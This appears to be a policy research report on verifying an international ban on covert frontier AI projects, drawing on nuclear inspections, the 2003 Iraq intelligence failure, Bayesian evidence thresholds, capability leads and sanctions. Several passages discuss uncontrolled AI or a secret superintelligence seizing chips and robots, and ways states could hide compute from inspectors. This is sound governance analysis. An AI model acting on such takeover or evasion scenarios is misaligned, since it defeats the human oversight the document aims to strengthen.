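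*Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether foreign countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct, and accuracy improved greatly in the 1960s as analysts learned from early mistakes. Judging a government's intentions is easier in one respect than finding its hidden plant, because analysts don't need to work out where the plant is. *Misunderestimation* (2006) describes how American analysts overestimated the progress of some weapons programs and underestimated that of others.

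### How far the comparison with AI holds

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, notes that critics of the comparison often cite differences between the two technologies. Several of these differences affect how easily inspectors could find a secret project.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI | Easier to monitor |
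|---|---|---|---|
| Physical traces | Particles that can survive for years | No chemical residue | Nuclear |
| Ordinary uses | Mostly reactors, medicine and research | Millions of chips in commercial use | Nuclear |
| Time needed | Usually years to produce enough material | Days to months for some forbidden runs | Nuclear |
| Copying | Every bomb needs more material | Anyone with the weights can copy them | Nuclear |
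| Electricity | Under 1 MW for Fordow's centrifuges | 10 MW for 10,000 H100s | AI, at large sites |
| Supply of equipment | Many firms can make centrifuge parts | A few firms make the best chips | AI, for new chips |

Iraq's buried cables suggest that electricity use helps inspectors less than it appears to. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) point out in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that a state could put a data center inside a power plant to mask its energy use, or pump the heat into a large body of water.

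The narrow chip supply chain helps enforcement. Once Iran learned to make its own centrifuges, export controls could slow its program but not stop it. The leading chip factories would be much harder to replace. But a state that already had hidden chips could exceed compute limits before it was exposed. The quickest exposures in the first table took three years. In that time, 200,000 hidden H100-equivalents could perform about 7.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than seven times the ceiling in *A Narrow Path*.

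Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that the comparison between nuclear treaties and AI is "methodological, not strategic". Some arms control agreements worked because each side accepted that the other could destroy it. If a lead in AI could give one country a lasting monopoly, the leader would have less reason to accept monitoring. Daley also warns that inspections detailed enough to reassure a rival may expose secrets the rival could use. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the arms talks of the early 1970s because it feared espionage.

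The lack of residue from computing may matter most once inspectors have identified a suspicious site. At Kalaye Electric, inspectors found uranium even after Iran had renovated the building. If a state removed the chips from a secret data center before an inspection, the remaining power lines and cooling equipment would not show what the chips had computed. Inspectors at Yongbyon could date the plutonium separations from a few samples, but a chip used for a training run looks the same as one used to answer questions.

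Engineers could design chips to supply some of the missing evidence. Baker suggests that chips could keep a log of their activity that reveals any tampering, and concludes that with enough preparation, verifying rules on large-scale AI development would pose challenges similar to ones nuclear inspectors have already managed. Under deliberately pessimistic assumptions, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimates that countries could verify rules on AI in data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort, partly by installing special monitoring hardware there. Neither logs nor monitoring hardware would help with chips that a state had already hidden, because the state would not install either on those chips.

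## False accusations and the Iraq intelligence failure of 2003

In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons program from them. In 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq to remove weapons that it no longer had. An international monopoly on frontier AI has to avoid both mistakes, because a secret project that it overlooks may succeed, and a false accusation could start a needless war and make the next accusation harder to believe.

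### False alarms and misses

A false alarm is an accusation against an innocent site, and a miss is a failure to flag a guilty one. Suppose inspectors score buildings on their power use, cooling and purchases, and investigate every building above a cutoff. Lowering the cutoff flags more hidden data centers but also more hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and raising it has the opposite effect. Inspectors need better evidence to reduce both errors at once.

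Because violations are rare, even a good test can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose that 2 percent of 10,000 suspicious sites are violations, and that a test catches 90 percent of violations and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent sites. It flags 180 guilty sites and 490 innocent ones. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a flagged site is guilty:

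(0.02 × 0.90) ÷ (0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.27

With a stricter cutoff, inspectors might catch 60 percent of violations and flag only 1 percent of innocent sites. The chance that a flagged site was guilty would rise to 55 percent, but inspectors would miss 80 violations instead of 20.

A second, independent test as accurate as the first works better. If inspectors apply it to the 670 flagged sites, 162 guilty sites and about 25 innocent ones test positive again, raising the probability of guilt to about 87 percent. But if both tests rely on the same source, the probability stays at 27 percent, because an informant who tells one story to two agencies has given only one piece of evidence. Partial dependence is nearly as bad. If the second test merely repeats the first result 80 percent of the time, a second positive raises the probability only to 31 percent.

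### The case against Iraq

In October 2002 American intelligence agencies issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their most authoritative kind of assessment. It said Iraq had biological weapons, had probably stockpiled up to 500 tons of chemical weapons, and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. President George W. Bush later appointed the WMD Commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to find out how the agencies had gone wrong. Its *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) traces the main claims to a few pieces of weak evidence.

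The nuclear claim rested mostly on aluminum tubes that Iraq had tried to buy in 2001. The CIA thought they were for centrifuges, while the Department of Energy, which had the government's best nuclear experts, thought they were for rockets. Their alloy and dimensions matched those of tubes in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. Army analysts told the CIA that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets, but later said they had not known the declared rocket's dimensions. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency declined because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. The estimate also cited the price, up to $17.50 a tube, as a sign of high priority, although an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department a higher price, $19.27.

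A foreign intelligence service also reported that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of uranium. The US embassy in Rome obtained documents about the deal in October 2002. State Department analysts soon doubted them, but the CIA did not check them for months. Bush meanwhile told Congress that Iraq had sought African uranium, citing the British government. When the IAEA received copies of the documents, it immediately recognized them as forgeries. One mentioned a meeting on "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that date was a Friday.

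The claim about biological weapons depended on an Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball, who described mobile laboratories in almost 100 reports. He spoke only to a foreign intelligence service, and the Pentagon office that passed on his reports did not try to vet him. Three other informants seemed to confirm his story, with one report each. American intelligence had warned in May 2002 that one of the three was a fabricator, but nobody withdrew his report, so it was used in both the estimate and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN in February 2003. Another of the three took back his story after the war. When American forces captured two suspicious trailers, Curveball identified parts of them from photographs, but the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen.

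### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 after a four-year absence. By the end of February, the team responsible for missiles and for chemical and biological weapons had made more than 550 unannounced inspections. Its head, Hans Blix, told the Security Council on March 7 that the team had found no evidence of mobile or underground weapons facilities (United Nations, 2003). It had found one real violation, a missile that could fly farther than the permitted 150 kilometers, and Iraq had begun destroying these missiles. Mohamed ElBaradei, who led the IAEA, reported no sign of a revived nuclear program.

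Neither Blix nor ElBaradei declared Iraq innocent. Blix wanted months more to check sites, documents and witnesses. The IAEA's *Fifteenth Consolidated Report of the Director General* (2003) says the agency ran out of time to complete its assessment, and that the forgery of the documents did not prove Iraq had never sought uranium. Powell replied to ElBaradei that in 1991 the agency had been days away from deciding that Iraq had no nuclear program. He also said that a government that truly wanted to disarm would be flooding the inspectors with information. The invasion began less than two weeks after Powell's reply.

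The Iraq Survey Group, a team set up by the Pentagon and the CIA, then searched occupied Iraq from May 2003 to September 2004 (Duelfer, *The Iraq Survey Group and the Search for WMD*). It concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991 and had probably destroyed its biological weapons in 1991 and 1992. It found no evidence of mobile laboratories and judged that the tubes were for rockets.

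### Why the agencies were wrong

The WMD Commission thought it reasonable to suspect Iraq, given its past deceptions. But the analysts had underestimated Iraq before 1991 and were determined not to do so again. In effect, they came to require proof that Iraq did not have weapons. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a likely "cover story" and so treated the denial as further evidence of guilt. Frequent briefings based on one source also looked like independent confirmation. Some CIA officers had serious doubts about Curveball before Powell's speech, but nobody told him.

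Two British inquiries focused more on how uncertain intelligence became confident public claims. Lord Butler's 2004 review found that the government's published dossier on Iraq had left out warnings about how limited the intelligence was. John Chilcot's inquiry reached a similar conclusion in 2016. According to The Conversation's *Chilcot scolds Britain's intelligence community for its role in the Iraq war*, Chilcot also criticized the Foreign Office for giving ministers more definite advice than the underlying intelligence assessments supported. Middle East Eye's *Chilcot report on intelligence failings by the UK government* includes the finding that officials never examined the possibility that Iraq no longer had the weapons.

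How much the intelligence mattered to the decision to invade is disputed. The WMD Commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, but it had no authority to investigate how politicians used those judgments. Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* argues that intelligence failures cannot be blamed for the invasion, citing claims that Bush did not read the whole estimate and that the campaign to sell the war began before the agencies wrote it.

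In *The mother of all post-mortems*, the political scientist Jervis (2017) asks why neither country's agencies reconsidered in the last month before the war, when Iraq was finally cooperating and inspectors still found nothing. Jervis conjectures that the American agencies knew by the end of 2002 that the war would happen whatever they said, and stopped doing serious work. If so, better sensors would not have helped. An AI regime would have to judge the evidence before its members committed themselves to a response.

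Jervis also warns about hindsight. If weapons had turned up in Iraq, few people would have cared that the evidence was weak. Conversely, a regime enforcing an AI monopoly would still make some false accusations even if it judged evidence carefully. American agencies did assess Libya's nuclear and chemical programs correctly in the same period.

Iraq also made itself hard to believe. It had destroyed its biological weapons in secret, and only a few of Saddam Hussein's advisers knew about some of his decisions to disarm. *Regime Strategic Intent*, a chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's report, concludes that he wanted to end sanctions while keeping the ability to rebuild his weapons programs afterward. Jervis points out that the United States and Britain did not try to assure him that he could stay in power if he disarmed, so he had less reason to disclose the truth about his weapons programs.

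### Proving that there is no secret project

*Verification for International AI Governance* lists the unequal burden of proof for negative claims among the main challenges for AI agreements. Proving that a country has no hidden data center is harder than proving that it has one, because however many buildings inspectors check, there could still be one somewhere else. Even occupying a country may not rule out hidden sites. The Iraq Inquiry notes that the Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, still left open a small possibility that some weapons remained.

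Repeated unsuccessful searches should make a government less confident that a secret project exists. If five independent searches each had a 50 percent chance of finding the project and all five fail, a government that was 90 percent sure of the project should lower its estimate to 22 percent. But if the government assumes that the rival can hide anything, no failed search will lower its estimate. Governments could guard against this by writing down, before each search begins, how likely the search is to find the project if it exists.

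An innocent state can help inspectors confirm its innocence instead of just waiting for their searches to find nothing. In 2003 Iraq offered to measure the remains of anthrax it had destroyed without witnesses. Blix replied that the results would be open to interpretation, and that inspectors would also have to establish how much Iraq had made. A state that shredded 50,000 broken AI chips without witnesses would have the same problem. It should invite inspectors to watch the shredding and record the serial numbers. It could also let its researchers give interviews abroad, where their own government could not listen. Iraqi scientists refused private interviews at first, and only a few had agreed by March 2003.

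An innocent state may have good reasons to refuse access. Suppose that 95 percent of guilty states would refuse to open a military data center, and that half of innocent states would too. If the estimated chance of guilt was 10 percent beforehand, a refusal would raise it only to 17 percent.

Daley describes how such refusals can lead to more refusals. A state limits access because it fears espionage, which leaves doubts about its compliance. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand more access, and the state becomes more fearful. AI could make this worse by helping inspectors work out military or commercial secrets from apparently harmless records. Daley proposes that inspectors use methods that reveal only whether the state has complied, and that the state be able to check what they collected. For example, equipment might report whether a training run exceeded the limit but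 nothing about the model. Nobody has shown that this can work against a hostile government. Daley concludes that "We will not prove the negative" and that the aim should be to detect serious cheating early enough to respond.

### Who should judge the evidence

The Iraq case supports giving an international body access to the accuser's evidence. The IAEA quickly exposed the forged documents once it had them, and it was right about the tubes. But it had nearly cleared Iraq in 1991, when Iraq was guilty, and in 2003 it complained that governments gave it little usable information. Intelligence agencies hold back evidence to protect their sources, which makes it hard for others to discover that two reports came from the same person.

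Daley suggests that the United States and China jointly govern a technical body, with specialists whom both sides trust to examine secret material. If each country could veto a finding, false accusations would be rarer, but a guilty superpower could protect itself. A majority vote would remove the veto, but a superpower might ignore a judgment against it. Either way, the judges should publish dissents, because a minority can be right, as the Energy Department was about the tubes when most other agencies disagreed.

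The judges also need to agree in advance on which doubts matter. In the test ban debates, opponents pointed out that a country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was possible but difficult, and each side chose the assumptions that suited it. Daley wants experts to test in advance how a country could evade an AI agreement, with the results independently replicated and their ranges of uncertainty published. Similar work by seismologists and other experts for the nuclear test ban took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

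### How much proof each response needs

Let p be the probability of guilt, F the harm done by a response if the accused is innocent, and W the harm done by holding that response back if the accused is guilty. Responding is better when pW is greater than (1 − p)F, or

p > F ÷ (F + W)

The ratios below are only illustrative.

| Response | F ÷ W | Probability of guilt needed |
|---|---|---|
| Request for records | 1/99 | 1% |
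| Short-notice inspection | 1/19 | 5% |
| Temporary shutdown of a data center | 1 | 50% |
| Broad sanctions | 4 | 80% |
| Military strike | 19 | 95% |

One positive test, if it meant a 27 percent chance that the site was guilty, would justify an inspection but not a shutdown. Two independent positive results would justify sanctions but not a strike. These standards require reliable probabilities, which the agencies that assessed Iraq's biological weapons with "high confidence" did not have. Compliance would be easier to check under a rule that any serious accusation must rest on two sources traced to their origins.

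### The argument against waiting

In September 2002 Condoleezza Rice, Bush's national security adviser, warned that the smoking gun could be a mushroom cloud. Jervis writes that the September 11 attacks made American and British leaders less willing to tolerate unlikely but disastrous risks. The argument seems even stronger for superintelligence. If a secret project could kill everyone, W is enormous, and the formula appears to justify an attack on very slight suspicion.

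Taken literally, this policy would be reckless. If each of twenty countries had a 2 percent chance of having a secret project, the policy could mean attacking all twenty to stop an average of 0.4 projects. Some of those countries might have nuclear weapons, so F could be enormous too.

The argument is also limited to attacking or doing nothing, although governments could inspect first. Suppose an inspection takes a month, and the suspected project would take three years and is equally likely to be at any stage. For a site with a 27 percent chance of guilt, the chance that a project exists and finishes during that month is 0.27 ÷ 36, or about 0.75 percent. An immediate attack has a 73 percent chance of hitting an innocent site. According to the October 2002 estimate, Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon before 2007, so the months that Blix wanted would have added little nuclear risk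 even if the estimate had been right.

Waiting also has drawbacks. Powell and the Russian foreign minister, Igor Ivanov, disagreed about the war but agreed that the military buildup had helped make Iraq cooperate. According to Jervis, hot weather and the difficulty of sustaining political support made that pressure hard to keep up. An AI regime would need forms of pressure it could maintain while inspectors worked.

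The case for acting on weak evidence is strongest when a project may be nearly finished. If it could finish within a week, a month-long inspection would come too late. As Daley puts it, discovering a forbidden run after someone has trained and copied the model "provides information, not a warning". A low compute limit helps because a project that breaks it may still be far from superintelligence. Governments could also shut down a suspicious site while inspectors examine it, and compensate the owner if they find nothing. A shutdown requires much less proof than bombing the site, but it depends on the host government's cooperation, and that government may be running the project.

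## Whether a capability lead makes secret rivals harmless

A regime could safely miss a secret project if the project's AI were too weak to do serious harm. Plan A relies partly on the argument that AI progress depends on computation and a hidden project would have little of it, so the sanctioned projects would stay far ahead and could use their better AI to defend everyone. This argument doesn't apply to MIRI's halt, which leaves no sanctioned project to be ahead.

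Large developers can keep their lead even as computing gets cheaper. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better chips and algorithms. The access effect lets small developers train models that only large ones could afford before. The performance effect lets large developers use the same improvements to train even better models. Large developers therefore tend to discover new abilities first, including dangerous ones. If a sanctioned project learned in 2033 that AI could design a certain virus, and a secret project reached that level in 2040, governments would have seven years to prepare vaccines.

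### Plan A's estimate

In one branch of Plan A's scenario, China runs a secret project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 percent of the 200 million that exist at the start of 2029. A reader worked out that this project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. An unrestricted race in the same scenario gets there in 2031, roughly a year after the deal takes full effect, so the reader asked why the secret project would need more than ten years to do one year of work. The AI Futures Project replied that computation is a key driver of progress and that the secret project has very little. About half of the 200 million H100-equivalents would be doing AI research and development.

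*Introducing Plan A* estimates that reaching a decisive advantage would take more than a decade. It assumes a much larger hidden share of compute, 1.5 percent, which would be 3 million H100-equivalents in 2029.

The *Covert AI Projects* supplement combines a forecast of how many chips China could hide with a model of how fast a project with those chips would improve its AI. One number matters more than any other. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in computing makes the final climb to superintelligence, when AI does most of the research, six times slower. Its 80 percent interval is 3.5 to 8. If the same rule holds for larger cuts, then

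slowdown = 6^(log₁₀ R)

where R is the number of chips in an open race divided by the number in the secret project. The table applies this simplified formula, with 100 million chips in the open race. It shows how many years a secret project would need for one year of the open race's progress.

| Hidden H100-equivalents | R | If tenfold less computing is 3.5 times slower | 6 times slower | 8 times slower |
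|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 | 200 | 18 years | 62 years | 120 years |
| 1,500,000 | 67 | 10 years | 26 years | 44 years |
| 3,000,000 | 33 | 7 years | 15 years | 24 years |

The middle row is the supplement's median forecast of what China could divert, before accounting for the chance of detection. The table probably overstates the delay, because companies in a race would split the 100 million chips. If the fastest company had 20 million, the middle estimate for 500,000 hidden chips would fall from 62 years to 18, which is close to the scenario's 14. Applying a rule about tenfold differences to a 200-fold difference is also risky.

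The result also depends on several other assumptions. The secret project must not obtain the sanctioned projects' weights or learn too much by distilling their models. Most new algorithms must either stay out of its reach or be of little use to it. The deal must also start early. In the scenario, it starts about a year before AI can fully automate coding. If it started later, the secret project could begin with more capable models and would need to make less progress. This condition may not hold for long, since METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research in late 2026.

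The AI Futures Project says that many of its team members had different intuitions about secret projects and that it remains substantially uncertain. Most of its uncertainty about the sixfold slowdown comes from not knowing how fast algorithms are improving now.

### Two kinds of harm

A lead is most useful against harms that depend on how a rival's AI compares with everyone else's. Suppose two countries use AI to plan air campaigns and break each other's codes. The country with the worse AI gains little from having built it in secret, even if that AI would have been the best in the world five years earlier. The amount of computing power also matters. A secret project with 500,000 chips could run only one copy of an equally good model for every 400 that the rest of the world could run on 200 million chips.

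Other harms depend on reaching an absolute level of capability. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) imagines that physicists had discovered an easy way to make a nuclear explosion, by sending an electric current through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Anyone angry enough could then have destroyed a city. A government with a large arsenal of better bombs could have threatened retaliation, but some attackers would not have been deterred, and the arsenal could not have protected the city from them. An AI that could guide an amateur through making a pandemic virus would be similarly dangerous, however far behind the frontier it was.

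An AI system that nobody can control also belongs mainly in this category. Its makers might intend no harm, and trailing the leading laboratory would not make their system easier to control. But the system might do less damage in a world full of well-defended computers and capable AI than in today's.

### Whether better AI can defend against worse AI

*How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks. In both cases, when attackers and defenders both become more capable, the growth helps attackers at first and defenders later.

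A simplified version of the cyberattack case shows why. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, the attacker finds each with probability a, and the defender independently finds and repairs each with probability d. The expected number of flaws that the attacker can use is

100 × a × (1 − d)

Suppose an attacker and a defender search independently for the same flaws, and the attacker can use only those the defender misses. If each finds 10 percent of the flaws, the attacker can use 9 percent of the total. If each finds 50 percent, the attacker can use 25 percent, and if each finds 99 percent, the attacker can use only about 1 percent.

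A defender with a lead does better but may still not be safe. Suppose there are 100 flaws and each side finds them independently. If the attacker finds 50 percent and the defender finds 90 percent, the attacker will have about five flaws that the defender missed, and it may need only one. If the attacker finds 10 percent and the defender finds 99 percent, there is still about a 10 percent chance that the attacker has at least one. In reality, flaws that are easy for a weak AI to find are probably easy for a strong one too, which favors the defender. But the defender must also repair the flaws it finds on every affected computer, including those in hospitals.

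Disease is harder to defend against than software flaws. A sanctioned project might design a vaccine in a day, but factories would still have to make billions of doses and people would have to accept them. The project's lead would help most if it gave governments years of warning and they used that time to install air filters, stockpile protective equipment and watch for outbreaks. They could do little of this with a lead of a few months.

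The argument is weakest if the secret rival is a superintelligence. To keep a lead over it, the sanctioned project would need a superintelligence of its own, which would be just as hard to control. During Plan A's pause, the defenders would instead have millions or billions of genius-level AIs and nearly all the world's chips, and nobody knows whether they would defeat a smarter system running on a few hundred thousand chips.

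One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks the outcome depends on how a secret superintelligence would gain power. If it could design an invincible weapon and build it in a basement, a capability lead would not help. If it first had to build robots, factories and more chips, other countries would probably notice and could bomb them.

### How a lead can disappear

The present gap between American and Chinese AI suggests that following is much easier than leading. Anthropic calls computing the most important ingredient for developing frontier models, though it has a stake in the question because it competes with Chinese developers and supports export controls. ChinaTalk estimated that China had about a seventh of the world's AI computing, yet *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible capability gap at up to nine months.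 Chinese companies can read published research and distill American models. A secret project under Plan A would have far fewer chips than Chinese companies have now, but it could read even more research.

Theft could quickly end a capability lead. Lohn told the congressional commission that China's reasons to steal AI had been limited until recently, but that this was changing because the leading models now gave a tactical advantage, especially in hacking. Anthropic had not made its Mythos model generally available, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. AI companies also held a backlog of thousands of newly discovered software flaws, which defenders need in order to repair them but a thief could use to attack.

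A secret project that stole a sanctioned project's weights would still have few chips to run them on, so the sanctioned project would keep much of its military advantage. But the theft could immediately bring the secret project to a dangerous absolute level of capability. In Plan A's scenario, the sanctioned projects resume scaling in January 2030, after governments become confident that they can prevent such theft. The AI Futures Project says the projects could stay paused if governments were not confident, but that the plan depends to some extent on governments eventually agreeing whether theft is possible.

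Publishing research would gradually shrink the lead. Plan A makes research public but is designed to get most progress from adding chips, which a secret project cannot copy. The AI Futures Project expects companies to invest less in new algorithms if they have to share them. One critic doubts that this and regulation together would slow algorithmic progress by more than a factor of two.

That would not be enough to preserve the lead if everything published were useful to the secret project. MIRI assumes that the computation needed for a given result falls threefold a year. At half that speed, it would fall about 1.7-fold a year, or 240-fold in ten years. The 500,000 hidden chips could then do work that would have taken 120 million at the start, more than the whole world was using for AI research and development in 2029. The gain would be smaller because chips wear out and some methods work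 only at large scale. Another reader estimates that about 90 percent of algorithmic progress depends on scale. If that is true and remains so, the lead is much safer.

A sanctioned project can also give up its lead deliberately. Plan A's pause begins in the mid-2030s and ends around 2040, while a secret project would keep working. By the reader's dates, the secret project would match top human experts in 2043 and reach superintelligence in 2044, three to four years after the pause ends. But *Introducing Plan A* also describes the genius-level AIs as having about ten years to solve how to control superintelligence, and a pause that long would run past 2044.

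The sanctioned projects could end the pause early if they discovered a rival. With hundreds of times as many chips, they would probably move faster, but they would abandon the caution that was the purpose of the pause. The AI Futures Project replies that lie detectors and better ways to verify how chips are used would make governments very confident by 2040 that no secret project existed. It also thinks that somebody would very likely have detected a project with 500,000 chips even without these tools. This may be true, but the plan's safety would still depend on finding secret projects.

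### Keeping the chips or dismantling them

The same hidden stock would matter far more in a world that had destroyed its AI chips. A reader suggested that the United States and China dismantle many existing chips and the industry that makes them, so that countries would need 10 to 20 years to train frontier AI again if the agreement collapsed.

The AI Futures Project thought this might be as good as Plan A or better, but it worried about a secret project with 100,000 chips. Under Plan A, those chips would be 0.05 percent of the 2029 stock and would give their owner little advantage over other states. If the rest of the world had kept only a million chips, the secret project would have a tenth as many. By 2040 the project might have improved its algorithms by a factor of 10 to 100 and be a few years from automating AI research. Other countries could not quickly build anything to match it.

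The reader thought such a project would probably fail, putting the chance that spies would discover it at over 70 percent and expecting most of its chips to break after about five years. Even a successful secret AI would have few computers and robots to take over. In Plan A's world, by contrast, it might quietly gain control of a few percent of an enormous stock of chips and connect them to an economy already full of robots. The AI Futures Project did not think the comparison was obvious either way.

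Keeping the chips has another drawback. Tom Davidson of Forethought objects that Plan A accumulates "dry tinder", meaning chips that the rules keep out of dangerous research but that their owners could quickly redirect to it if the agreement collapsed. The AI Futures Project says that a version of Plan A could address this by restricting the number of chips more tightly than it restricts algorithms, and that limits on chips would be easier to enforce. Those limits would also make hidden chips more important. If a cap kept the world's stock at 20 million chips instead of 200 million, 500,000 hidden chips would be 2.5 percent of it instead of 0.25 percent.

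The safer choice therefore depends on which harm one fears most. Keeping the chips protects better against a secret rival that wants military superiority. Dismantling them leaves less hardware for an uncontrolled AI to seize and gives governments more time if the agreement fails.

### A supervised shadow project

Governments cannot rely on a lead without some idea of how far secret rivals have got. This would be harder to judge under a total halt, because after twenty years nobody outside a secret project would know what 100,000 chips could achieve. MIRI discusses a possible remedy in which international authorities could run a closely supervised "shadow" project with only as many chips as they thought a secret project had. The shadow project's progress would indicate what to expect from the secret one.

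The obvious objection is that the shadow project might create the system that the agreement forbids. One of the treaty's designers at MIRI sometimes thinks the idea amounts to asking the good guys to "chase a ghost off of a cliff", and at other times compares it to companies hiring people to break into their computers to test their security. The designer also points out that if international supervision could make such development safe, the world would not need a halt. The designer takes no firm position and would leave the matter to the treaty's negotiators.

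The size of the project makes the objection stronger. With 10,000 H100-equivalents, the low end of the same designer's guess for hidden chips, a shadow project could perform 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, or 35 times MIRI's limit on a training run. With 500,000, the high end, it could perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 1,700 times the limit. Under a halt, the larger version might well be the most advanced AI project in the world, and the rivals it was meant to imitate would have strong reason to steal its algorithms and weights.

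The results would also be uncertain. A secret team might have a good idea that the shadow team missed, so slow progress by the shadow team would not prove that the secret team was also slow. Several independent shadow teams would give a better estimate, but each would add to the danger.

A smaller project could avoid most of the risk by training only models well below the danger level and measuring how much the computation needed to train them fell each year. Governments could then estimate what a rival might do with a larger hidden stock of computing hardware, although they would miss any ability that appeared only at large scale. They could also rely on intelligence work. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends that a central project have a division to track adversaries' progress and prepare responses to events such as the theft of its weights. Such a division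 would create no new dangerous AI, but it could track only the rivals that someone had found.

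## Deterrence and economic sanctions

Dissuading people from starting a secret project takes fewer resources than stopping one already under way. Deterrence by punishment threatens violators with penalties that outweigh the expected gain, such as sanctions or prison. Deterrence by denial makes an attempt unlikely to succeed, for example by keeping chips out of violators' reach.

### When a threat is enough

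Suppose that following the rules is worth V to a government, cheating successfully is worth W, and cheating is worth −L if the regime catches it in time. If the chance of that is q, cheating is worth (1 − q)W − qL on average. The government does at least as well by complying when

q ≥ (W − V) ÷ (W + L)

The values below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

| Situation | V | W | L | Chance of catching it that the regime needs |
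|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate prize | 1 | 20 | 10 | 63% |
| Large prize | 1 | 100 | 10 | 90% |
| Decisive prize | 1 | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Large prize, heavier penalty | 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| Large prize, better reward for complying | 10 | 100 | 10 | 82% |
| Large prize, fear that a rival is cheating | −5 | 100 | 10 | 95% |

The threat of punishment deters a government less as the prize grows. To deter a government that valued success at 1,000 with only a 50 percent chance of catching it, the regime would need a penalty of 998, which may be more than it could impose. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting control over its rivals might accept years of poverty for a fair chance at it. It might also be too powerful to punish once it succeeded, so only detection before that point counts.

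W, the value a violator places on success, depends on what it believes about superintelligence. MIRI's researchers expect superintelligence to kill everyone, including its makers, and a government that agreed would not need to be deterred. A government that thought success was equally likely to gain it 100 or lose it 100 would value success at zero and also prefer to comply. Threats matter most against leaders who think they can control what they build, so evidence that they are wrong might deter them more than a heavier penalty.

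Denial reduces the chance that an undetected project succeeds. If that chance fell to one in ten, and failure left the government where it started, escaping detection would be worth about 11 on average instead of 100. The regime would then need to catch 47 percent of violators instead of 90 percent. Making the penalty ten times larger would lower the required percentage by slightly less.

Researchers are easier to deter than governments because they gain less from the project. If joining a secret laboratory is worth 3 to a researcher, staying in legal work is worth 1, and prison is worth −10, then a chance of prison just over 15 percent is enough to deter them. But the threat of prison does little to deter a researcher whose own government runs the laboratory.

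### How often sanctions work

The best-known attempt to count successful sanctions is *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* by Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues (2007). They examined 204 cases that began between 1914 and 2000. They scored each case from one to four on how far the sanctioning country got what it wanted, and again on how much the sanctions contributed, then multiplied the two scores. They counted nine or more as a success, so a case qualified if sanctions made a modest contribution to a partly achieved goal. By this measure, 70 cases, or 34 percent, succeeded.

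Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, re-examined the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition. He concluded that force had settled 18 of the 40, 8 showed no evidence of the demanded concession, 6 were not economic sanctions, and 3 were unclear. That left 5 successes, about 4 percent of all the cases.

Much of the gap arises because Pape asked whether sanctions work without force, while Hufbauer and colleagues counted cases where sanctions helped. The second measure is more relevant to an AI regime that kept military action in reserve, but the regime could not treat the 34 percent as a success rate for sanctions alone. Among cases aimed at reducing a country's military strength, 31 percent succeeded, and most of those successes also involved covert or military action.

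Sanctions have also worked less often against the kinds of violators that would be of most concern under an AI regime. They succeeded in 46 percent of cases between friendly countries and 19 percent between adversaries, and they worked less often against autocracies than against democracies. In the median case, the sanctioning economy was about 105 times as large as the target's. Hufbauer and colleagues found that relative size made little difference to the outcome, but few of their cases involved a target with an economy comparable in size to that of the United States or China today.

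### Why successful threats are hard to see

Suppose 100 governments consider a forbidden project. Eighty depend on trade with the countries threatening sanctions, and they decide against it. The other 20 go ahead, and sanctions persuade four of them to stop. A historian who studied only imposed sanctions would find a success rate of 20 percent, although the policy prevented or stopped 84 of the 100 projects.

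Governments that would give in to sanctions tend to give in to the threat, so the ones that end up under sanctions are mostly those prepared to endure them. Drezner (2003), in *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion*, concluded from this selection effect that most successful coercion should end at the threat stage. Later data support this. Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Sanctions*, report a success rate of about a quarter for imposed sanctions, and over half when threats are included.

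The political scientist Nicholas Miller applied the idea to nuclear weapons in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). In the late 1970s, American laws made the threat of sanctions against countries seeking the bomb more credible. Miller finds that sanctions have since failed to halt existing programs, but that the threat has kept states that depended on the United States from starting one. Most of the governments that went ahead were isolated and had little to lose. In *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014), Miller argues that the threat can also stop an existing program if the government depends on the United States and had underestimated the risk of sanctions.

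This argument is hard to test because nobody can observe a weapons program that a government decided against. States that depend on the United States often have its military protection too, which gives them another reason not to build a bomb. Suppliers of nuclear equipment also tightened their export rules in the 1970s. Miller's comparison of dependent and independent states makes the deterrent effect plausible, but it cannot fully separate the fear of sanctions from these other causes.

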